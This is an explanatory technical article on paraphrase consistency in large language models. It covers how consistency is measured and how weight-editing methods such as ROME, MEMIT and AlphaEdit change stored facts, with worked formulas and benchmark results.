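# Model editing for semantic consistency in large language models, and the interpretability methods that guide it

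## What does it mean for a language model to be semantically consistent?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. It is semantically consistent if it gives the same answer to inputs that have the same meaning but different wording. Many models are far from consistent. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) showed the medical model MedGemma-4B a chest X-ray and asked "Is there pleural effusion?" The model answered with a strong yes. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it leaned slightly towards no.

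The usual way to fix inconsistency is to train the model further on examples that pair many wordings with one answer. Model editing instead changes a chosen part of the trained model, either its weights (the stored numbers that make it up) or its activations (the signals that pass through it while it runs). To choose the part, editors use interpretability research, which tries to work out what each part of a model does. This analysis may identify the wrong part, and an edit may do less than it appears to. Checking for either problem requires a clear definition of consistency and a way to measure it.

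*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Authors often coin their own, and some of these contradict one another. The sense that matters for editing is close to the one in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023), where a consistent model gives equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs. Paraphrases are equivalent inputs because they reword a question or instruction without changing its meaning. The answer may be right or wrong, as long as it stays the same across paraphrases.

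### ParaRel, and why accuracy is a separate matter

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), using a dataset called ParaRel. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Each pattern has a slot for a subject and a blank for the answer, as in "X originally aired on ___" and "X premiered on ___". If X is *Seinfeld*, a consistent model fills both blanks with the same network. They tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019 that fill gaps in a sentence, whereas today's chatbots continue a text.

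To score a relation with n patterns, the researchers compared the model's answers across all n(n−1)/2 pairs of patterns for each known fact, and measured the share of pairs on which the answers matched. They left out seven relations for which several answers can be right (Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria), so the consistency figures cover only the other 31. They also let the model choose only among known objects of the relation, which made the task easier than real use.

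BERT-large, the most consistent model tested, gave the same answer to both prompts in only 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It got 48.1% of facts right with the standard wording, but only 29.5% right with every wording. Agreement ranged from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership. Even when two prompts shared vocabulary and syntax and differed only in details such as tense or word order, the answers matched just 78.7% of the time.

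A model's answers can be consistent without being accurate. BERT-large gave three different answers, Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg, to three wordings of the question of where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born. But it answered Microsoft to all three wordings of the question of who developed Yahoo! Messenger, which is perfectly consistent but wrong, even though the product's name contains the correct answer, Yahoo.

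Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate, so a model can be perfectly consistent without using the subject of the question. Training for consistency can cause a similar failure. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma using only a penalty for disagreement between paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. *PSF-Med* (2026), which presents the benchmark they used, found that medical models with more consistent answers also tended to give the same answers when the image was removed, so some of their consistency came from ignoring the image.

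Studies disagree on whether consistent models also tend to be accurate. Elazar and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two, from 0.67 to 0.82 depending on the model. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) found no such link in free-text answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. As Meta's OPT models grew from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, their truthfulness score fell from 40.0 to 35.2, while the share of equivalent answer pairs rose from 27.7% to 37.6%. The choice of questions probably explains much of the conflict, since a bigger model may repeat a popular misconception more consistently across different wordings of a question.

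### Randomness and logic

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software running it then either picks the most likely piece each time (greedy decoding) or samples one at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the sampling strays from the most likely piece. With random sampling, a model can contradict itself even when the wording of the question stays the same, which is a different fault from sensitivity to paraphrase. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate measured inconsistency, because it makes the model produce text it would not normally produce. Raj and colleagues saw this effect in the largest OPT model they tested in full, where the share of equivalent answer pairs dropped from 37.6% under greedy decoding to 14.2% under random sampling.

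Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of wording from random variation most cleanly, in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied models that grade other models' output, and gave each grader five wordings of the same grading instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the temperature near zero, five reruns of an unchanged instruction had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average fell to 0.40 in their main breakdown (the text also gives 0.24). Random variation between runs explains little of that drop. At a temperature of 0.7, however, reruns of an unchanged instruction had a kappa of only 0.39, so an experimenter who tested paraphrases at that setting could mistake noise for a wording effect. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sample answers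 across many paraphrases, then split the model's total uncertainty into a share that comes from wording and a remainder.

Logical consistency concerns whether a model's answers to related questions with different meanings fit together. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question-answering model, Macaw, that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" A paraphrase test would not catch this error, because the three questions have different meanings. Current test suites, such as the one in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), check transitivity (the rule broken in the sparrow case), implication, negation, and mutual exclusivity. Novikova and colleagues group semantic consistency with these rules, defining it as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing. A model can still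 pass a test of semantic consistency and fail one of logical consistency, or the reverse. Logical consistency also matters when an edit changes a fact that implies other facts.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and editing methods differ mainly in which part of the transformer they change. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta used in much of the editing work, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each block adds something to this running vector, called the residual stream, and passes the sum on.

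Each block contains many attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. In "Paris is the capital of", for example, a head can bring something about Paris forward to the position of the last word. The MLP layer works on one position at a time and transforms what has gathered there. Many editing methods treat it as a store of facts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, write the arithmetic of one block in two lines:

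aᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ

xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + mᵢ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream as it enters block i, hᵢⱼ is the output of attention head j, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP layer. Because these terms are added together, a researcher can isolate the contribution of a single head and add to it or remove it without rebuilding the rest.

After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final token position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities. A chatbot-style model processes text from left to right, so only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the activity at that position as a summary of the prompt.

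Model editing can change either a model's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular prompt, so they differ with every input. Changes to the weights are permanent, whereas activations must be adjusted each time the model runs.

Paraphrases are different strings of tokens, so their activations differ from the start. For the answers to match, that difference has to fade or stop mattering before the final scores. Elazar and colleagues point out that training does not explicitly aim for this. In sentences about capital cities, they found that BERT-large's last-layer vectors at the position of the blank clustered mainly by sentence pattern and much less by country, even though the model was highly consistent on this relation. Across relations,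 the strength of the clustering was almost unrelated to the consistency of the answers. They concluded that only part of the representation determines the answer. Every attempt to edit a model for consistency assumes that such a part exists and can be found.

### Ways to measure it

Pairwise agreement, the ParaRel score, is the most direct measure. It is the share of paraphrase pairs for which the model gives identical answers, and it suits one-word answers. For longer answers, Raj and colleagues replaced exact matching with a function that tests whether two answers are equivalent. On 903 answer pairs labelled by volunteers, a model that checks whether one answer entails the other correlated best with the human labels, at 0.70.

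All-paraphrases-correct accuracy is stricter because it counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every wording. BERT-large reached 29.5% on this measure. Constant answers do not inflate the score, since the baseline that always gives the most common answer scores no higher than its plain accuracy of 23.1%.

Yang and colleagues score free-text answers by mean pairwise cosine similarity, a measure they take from Rabinovich and colleagues. Each answer is converted into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is the average cosine of the angle between every pair of vectors. A score of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Similar answers can still conflict, as "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "The treaty was signed in 1884" do. Raj and colleagues found this problem with BERTScore, a related similarity measure, which stayed between 88.8 and 92.3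 for all the models they tested with greedy decoding. On the same answers, scores from a detector of equivalent meaning ranged from 17.1% to 62.2%.

For classification tasks, Yang and colleagues use the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, a template being one fixed wording of the instruction. They run the whole test set under each template, compute one accuracy per template, and report how far these accuracies spread. A low spread is supposed to mean high consistency. Ten yes/no questions are enough to show the problem:

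| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Template B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Both templates score 70%, so the standard deviation is zero, the best possible value. Yet the templates disagree on six of the ten questions (1 to 3 and 8 to 10), since a right and a wrong answer to a yes/no question are opposites. Pairwise agreement and all-paraphrases-correct accuracy are both 40%. If two templates differ in accuracy, some answers must have changed, but answers can also change when the spread is small. An edit that shrinks the spread may therefore only have brought the templates' accuracies closer together.

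Calculating the deviation separately for each question removes the flaw. The *RoParQ* (2025) benchmark does this for three variants of each question, averages the results, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm so that a higher score means more consistency. In the ten-question case, each of the six disputed questions would now count. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) instead measures how likely a model is to be right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. It compares hypothetical models that are each 80% accurate overall. One gets either every wording of a problem right or every wording wrong, and scores 1. Another gets four in five wordings of every problem right, and scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. All of the second model's errors depend on wording, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

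Flip rate is the share of paraphrase pairs on which a yes/no answer changes. With two wordings per question, it is one minus the pairwise agreement, so 60% in the example above. Sadanandan and Behzadan compute it from the margin, m = log p(Yes) − log p(No), which is positive when yes is more probable and changes sign when the answer flips. The margin difference, |m − m′|, also measures changes that don't flip the answer. In the pleural effusion case, the margin went from 8.75 to −0.625, a difference of 9.375. A fall from 8.75 to 0.5 would leave the answer at yes, so the flip rate would not count it.

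A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. MedGemma's rate was 14.6% on 158 yes/no questions, with a mean margin difference of 1.63. For the broader PSF-Med evaluation set, the same authors cite a rate of 0.16% of pairs.

### How inconsistent models are now

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two datasets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models answered in free text, with no randomness in decoding. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then any that failed either a check by a language model or a test of whether the paraphrase and the original entail each other.

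Average accuracy changed little between original and paraphrased questions, usually by less than five points and never by more than 7.3. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) had found something similar with 34 models and five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Results on individual questions were far less stable. In the table below, the first figure is the mismatch rate, the percentage of questions on which the verdict for the original wording (correct, incorrect or, on the factual sets, not attempted) differs from the majority verdict across paraphrases. The second is the percentage of paraphrase sets that contain at least two different verdicts.

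| Model (Faghih and colleagues) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 / 30 | 9 / 21 | 3 / 15 | 5 / 8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15 / 35 | 14 / 26 | 4 / 16 | 6 / 12 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 22 / 47 | 23 / 39 | 11 / 32 | 12 / 21 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2 / 5 | 18 / 33 | 6 / 22 | 8 / 18 |

On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B showed the same pattern as the ten-question example. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but the verdict differed on 23% of questions. The model lost some right answers and gained as many others.

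Qwen-2.5 7B gets the seemingly best result in the table, 2% on SimpleQA, because it consistently declines to answer, much like the dummy model discussed earlier. In a separate run on a subset of those questions, it declined 97% of the time and was right on about half a percent.

Bad paraphrases could account for part of the second figure. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty, a set of five contains at least one about 23% of the time. The mismatch rate is less affected, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes the majority answer. Faghih and colleagues also report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions.

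Larger models were more consistent, as were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, but neither change eliminated the problem. Many wrong answers also depended on phrasing. In some cases, accuracy rose by 30 points when a question counted as correct if the model answered at least one paraphrase of it correctly. Some of that gain will be luck, since more attempts give the model more chances to be right. The rest suggests that the model has the knowledge but that the wording determines whether it gives the right answer, a fault that editing might fix.

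People's judgments also vary with wording, but less than models' do. Subasic and colleagues gave ten human annotators the same reworded grading instructions that they gave the models, and agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for the humans and 0.40 for the models. The gap depended heavily on the task. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.90 when checking whether an answer follows from supplied evidence, but only 0.24 on open-ended grading from 1 to 10.

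Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid the risk of faulty paraphrases by keeping the question's wording and adding a harmless sentence on the same topic before it, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They then compare 30 answers without the sentence to 30 with it. This tests stability under irrelevant context, which is closely related to semantic consistency. Across 16 models and six benchmarks, stable answers were more often correct. On the arithmetic set, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On high-school statistics the figure was only 60%, and that set included a cluster of questions that models got wrong in the same way with or without the extra sentence.

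It is harder to say how far these findings apply to the best models of late 2026. The newest systems in the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from spring 2025. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's grades with GPT-4o's but did not report how much GPT-5.1's own grades shift between wordings, so the comparison does not support their claim that newer models have the same problem. The best hint of a trend comes from Wu and colleagues, who plotted 26 models by release date on the statistics benchmark and found newer ones steadier. Even the strongest models they tested changed some answers when an irrelevant sentence came first.

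## How does editing change a fact stored in a model's weights?

The most studied kind of model editing changes single facts. Researchers represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They change the weights so that the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with a different object, such as "Paris". Tests often use false facts like this one because the unedited model gives them a low probability, so a high probability after the edit must come from the edit itself.

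The same procedure could fix an inconsistent answer. If a model places the tower in Seattle under some wordings of a question and in Portland under others, an editor can use one wording to write Seattle into the weights. This fixes the inconsistency only if the edit carries over to the other wordings, which can be partly worked out from the mathematics of the edit.

### What a good edit has to do

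An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for editing. It has generality if the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of that prompt, and locality if answers to unrelated questions don't change. Most papers call these properties efficacy, generalization and specificity. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" tests generality, and "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" tests locality.

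Most tests of model editing use the datasets zsRE and CounterFact. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, an edit usually counts as reliable if the new answer is the model's top prediction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, from ParaRel in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Its usual score is more lenient and only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. An edit that changes Seattle to Paris passes if the model gives Paris 3% and Seattle 2%, even if the model would write something else.

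Generality is stricter than semantic consistency. If an edit fails and the model still gives the old answer to every wording, the model is perfectly consistent but its generality is zero. CounterFact uses the name "consistency" for a different score, which measures how closely the edited model's free text about the subject resembles reference texts about things that really have the new property.

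Locality is the hardest of the three to measure. The usual tests compare the edited model's answers with a fixed answer key, not with the model's answers before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the zsRE locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its answers matched the key on only about 33%. On the other 67%, it still scored 37.6% on a common measure that counts matching words or word fragments, because later parts of an answer are often easy to guess from earlier ones ("Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts"). They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. Older locality figures, including those below, are therefore rough.

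### An MLP layer as a key-value memory

Each MLP layer contains two main matrices. The first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector k. The output matrix, W, then turns k into the layer's output, v = Wk. Methods that treat the layer as a store of facts call k a key and v the value that the matrix returns for it. (Attention heads have "keys" and "values" too, but those are unrelated.)

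This view goes back to work from 1972 on linear associative memories. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of a matrix V are the values they should return, the best memory is the matrix W that minimizes the squared error between WK and V. If all the keys are at right angles, W can return every value exactly. If two keys overlap, changing the value stored for one also affects the value returned for the other.

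Meng, Bau and their co-authors hypothesized that the matrix acts as a memory of keys and values, even though nobody gives a language model a list of them in training. They built on an earlier observation by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers behave like key-value stores, and tested the hypothesis by writing new facts into the matrix.

For a fact about the Space Needle, the key forms at the last token of the name. By that position, attention heads in earlier layers have combined the parts of the name, so the key identifies the subject. The value contains properties of the subject, which attention heads in later layers move to the end of the prompt. The researchers used causal tracing to choose this position and layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing restores single internal states in a corrupted run to see which ones bring back the correct answer.

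### ROME, one fact at a time

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

The editor first computes the key k. Because the text before the subject affects the key, Meng and colleagues placed 20 short random texts in front of the subject, half five tokens long and half ten, and averaged the resulting keys. On a combined score for reliability, generality and locality, ROME reached 89.2 with the random texts and 86.1 without them.

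The next step is to find a new value v*. The weights stay frozen, and the editor treats the layer's output at the subject's last token as a free vector. Gradient descent adjusts this vector for up to 20 steps, until the model gives Paris a high probability after the editing prompt. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The resulting v* causes the later layers to produce Paris, and the method doesn't require anyone to interpret its entries.

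Finally, the editor changes W so that it returns v* for k. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k = v*

The solution takes a few lines. Because the original W was the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint introduces an unknown vector L, and the new matrix satisfies W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ. Subtract one equation from the other and write C for KKᵀ:

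(W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, so W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Inserting this into W′k = v* gives the unknown vector:

L = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator of L is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix returns now. The update is the column L multiplied by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. L sets the direction of the change, and the row sets how strongly the change applies to each input.

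The formula requires only C, the second-moment matrix of the keys stored in a model, so it can be used even though nobody has a full list of those keys. C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. They included keys from all kinds of tokens, not only those in subject names. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

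### How much of the edit a paraphrase receives

The same formula gives the effect on any other input. Suppose a paraphrase produces the key k′ at the last token of the subject. The edited matrix then returns

W′k′ = Wk′ + L(kᵀC⁻¹k′) = Wk′ + p(v* − Wk)

where p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The paraphrase receives a share p of the change intended for k. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derived this coefficient to study how an edit leaks into other facts, but the same algebra applies whether k′ comes from a paraphrase or from a question about something else. For an edit to be both general and local, p should be near 1 for paraphrases and near 0 for everything unrelated.

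For example, suppose k = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, meaning that ordinary text uses the second direction more heavily. Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0.25) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. A paraphrase with the key (1, 0) receives 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The table adds other keys and, for comparison, the shares with the identity matrix in place of C.

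| Key k′ | Cosine with k | Share using C | Share using the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (1, −4) | −0.51 | 0 | −1.5 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1.5) | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.25 |

The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally similar to k by cosine, but the first receives 0.8 of the edit and the second receives 0.2. ROME puts most of the change in the first direction because ordinary text uses it less, which disturbs other facts less. For a value change of size 1, the average squared disturbance to ordinary text is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. Using the identity matrix instead of the key covariance would make both shares 0.5 and raise the disturbance to 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 1.25. A key's share can also exceed 1, in which case its value changes by more than the value for k does.

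### Why word order matters

Because chatbot-style models read from left to right, words after the subject cannot alter the subject's key. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle can be found in" produce identical keys at "Needle", so p = 1 and both prompts receive the whole change at the edited layer. ROME averages its key over several contexts, so p may differ slightly from 1, but it is the same for both prompts. BERT and the other gap-filling models in the ParaRel study read in both directions, so words after the subject can alter its key.

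A prompt can receive the whole change and still not give the new answer, because the editor tuned v* to make the model output "Paris" for one particular prompt. If a prompt ends differently, attention heads in later layers may extract something else from the same value.

Text before the subject alters the key. "In which city is the Space Needle?" puts a few words before the name, and a long instruction or an earlier conversation puts many more. Averaging the key over random texts is meant to make the edit less sensitive to these differences. Using another name for the subject changes the key more, because the key then comes from different tokens. If an editor changes a fact about New York City, the formula doesn't ensure that the edit will have much effect on a question about the Big Apple.

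Reversing the sentence causes a related problem. In "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", the model has to produce the tower's name, so the name's key is not available to trigger the edit. Meng and colleagues note that changing the fact in both directions takes two separate edits.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured how far keys move when the text around a subject changes, by comparing statements, questions and instructions about the same subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys for one subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 across the three forms, while the keys for two different subjects had a similarity of about 0.04. The keys clearly identify the subject in each form, but as the table shows, a high cosine similarity does not determine the share.

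Liu and colleagues also measured the distance between the update's effect on a reworded prompt and its effect on the original. It averaged about 26.1 with the usual C and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. To judge whether this matters, they added random noise to the new value and measured how much it could tolerate before the model stopped giving the new answer. A value optimised for a single fact could tolerate about 92.9, far more than either distance, but one that had to serve several facts about the same subject could tolerate only about 23.3.

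Their explanation is that C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The toy example supports this for the key (1.5, 1), which overshoots by 0.4 with C but only 0.25 with the identity. However, the key (1, 1.5) overshoots by only 0.1 with C, which is less than with the identity. The measurements are better evidence than their general proof, which fails because it assumes that the difference between the two keys has no overlap with k once C⁻¹ has weighted the directions. Under that assumption, p would be exactly 1 and there would be no deviation to explain.

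### When other questions receive the edit

Because the key contains the subject but not the relation, "The Space Needle was built in" produces the same key as the prompt about its location and also receives the whole change. ROME's penalty on "Space Needle is a" limits the damage but does not always prevent it. After an edit that changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

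The shared key also makes it hard to edit two facts about one subject together. If an editor changes both the head of Apple and the location of its headquarters in one batch, the same key has to return two different values. A 2025 variant called MEMIT-Merge instead looks for one value that produces both new answers. In measurements by Liu and colleagues, this kind of value tolerated the least noise.

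Different subjects can also interfere with each other. Hu and colleagues computed the share p for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in models from the GPT-2, Llama and other families. Most shares were close to 0, especially in larger models. But in the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a share above 0.95, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" reached 1.00 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. ROME normally edits a middle layer, where other pairs overlap.

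Each edit also changes every other stored fact, and these unintended changes add together. Even if they are too small to notice after one edit, they can be large after a thousand.

### MEMIT, many facts at once

Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 successive ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new answer on only 21.0% of the edited zsRE prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With their method, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), GPT-J gave the new answer on 96.7% of the edited prompts and kept its accuracy on unrelated facts at 26.6%.

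MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. It relaxes the demand that the matrix return each new value exactly, and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, a 2024 paper, makes this connection explicit: the framework derives ROME and MEMIT from one objective, with an exact constraint for ROME and a least-squares one for MEMIT. For a batch of new keys K₁ and their values V₁, the solution is

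Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, and C₀ is the average second-moment matrix of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old facts more and writes new ones less completely.

When one fact is edited in one layer, relaxing the constraint weakens the edit by the same factor for every wording. If C₀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, as in the toy example, the edited key receives 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the intended change. The paraphrase, with key (1, 0), receives 44%, which is still 0.8 times as much as the edited prompt receives. When several facts are edited at once, each paraphrase also receives part of the changes intended for the other facts.

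MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8 at the subject's last token. Layer 3 then supplies one sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after changing each layer, because each change affects the layers above it. The argument about word order still applies, because words after the subject cannot affect the vector at its last token in any of these layers.

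### AlphaEdit, which confines the change to unused directions

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, so every batch of edits still damages old facts a little. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), aims to remove this trade-off by allowing weight changes only in directions orthogonal to the keys of the preserved facts.

If K₀ contains the keys to preserve, any update Δ with ΔK₀ = 0 leaves their values unchanged, since (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. Such updates lie in the null space of K₀. To find it, Fang and colleagues estimate K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and split it into directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the preserved keys lies along it. They discard the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01 and build a projection matrix P from the rest. Multiplying an update by P keeps only the part that lies along these remaining directions.

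The editor can then drop the term that protects old facts and minimise the error on the new ones, plus a penalty on the size of the update and another on interference with earlier edits. With Kₚ for the keys of those earlier edits, the solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a first edit of one fact, a paraphrase receives (kᵀPk′)/(kᵀPk) times as much change as the edited prompt. This weighting is stricter than ROME's because P removes the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, while C⁻¹ only reduces their influence. If the preserved keys in the toy example used only the second direction, the paraphrase (1, 0) would receive as much change as the edited prompt and (0, 1) would receive none. A subject-first rewording has k′ = k, so it still receives the same change as the edited prompt.

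Fang and colleagues' proof that AlphaEdit preserves old facts covers only an exact null space and the preserved keys in the sample. Their null space is approximate because they use a cut-off of 0.01. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the tests and largely confirmed the published scores on the original models. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 99.3% of the edited CounterFact prompts. But the locality score, which uses questions about closely related subjects, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The original paper reported almost the same drop for AlphaEdit, to 67.9%, and a larger one for MEMIT, to 51.6%.

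The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Results on newer model families were uneven, and large numbers of edits harmed both the model's general abilities and its refusals of unsafe requests.

### Editors that learn, and editors that add a memory

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, which identify a part of the model and then calculate a change to it. MEND, a learned editor, instead trains a small auxiliary network to convert the gradient that ordinary training would use to teach the new fact into a weight update. According to Meng and colleagues, such an editor takes hours to days to train, after which each edit takes about a tenth of a second. The editor's generality depends on what the auxiliary network has learned, so the share formula does not apply.

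External-memory editors leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters, and all other questions through the original model. A paraphrased question therefore gets the new answer only if the system detects that it concerns an edited fact. *ALOE* (2026) reports such failures in GRACE, a related method, whose memory activated on almost no rephrased prompts in tests with long series of edits.

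### The standard methods in 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with the ones described here. *ALOE* (September 2026) uses ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE and AlphaEdit as baselines. *DynEdit* (October 2026) uses MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, along with two newer methods for long texts and a form of fine-tuning. Lee, Shin and colleagues chose MEMIT and AlphaEdit as the most representative locate-then-edit methods for their study of editing in 12 languages, *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026). *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) also uses MEMIT to represent locate-then-edit methods.

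ROME is now mainly a historical reference and the simplest case to analyse. In the *ALOE* tests, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all reliability on CounterFact after long series of edits to two Llama models. AlphaEdit was the strongest of the older methods overall, but its locality on the newer Llama model was only 0.33 to 0.58.

Most newer variants keep the key-value view and change one part of the update. Liu and colleagues replace C with the identity matrix and optimise the new value over several wordings of each fact, which makes theirs one of the few variants designed with paraphrases in mind. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes only how the editor finds the new value. It adds a penalty that pushes most entries of the value change towards zero, so that different edits are less likely to affect the same entries.

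Other variants change the keys. A long text, such as a proof or a piece of code, contains too much for one value vector, so AnyEdit splits it into segments and stores a separate key and value for each. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) place the breaks where the model gives the next token the lowest probability, which makes the segments' keys less similar. They argue that the interference between two segments is proportional to the cosine similarity of their keys. This is not true in general, since two keys with the same cosine in the toy example received shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Less similar keys may still interfere less in practice.

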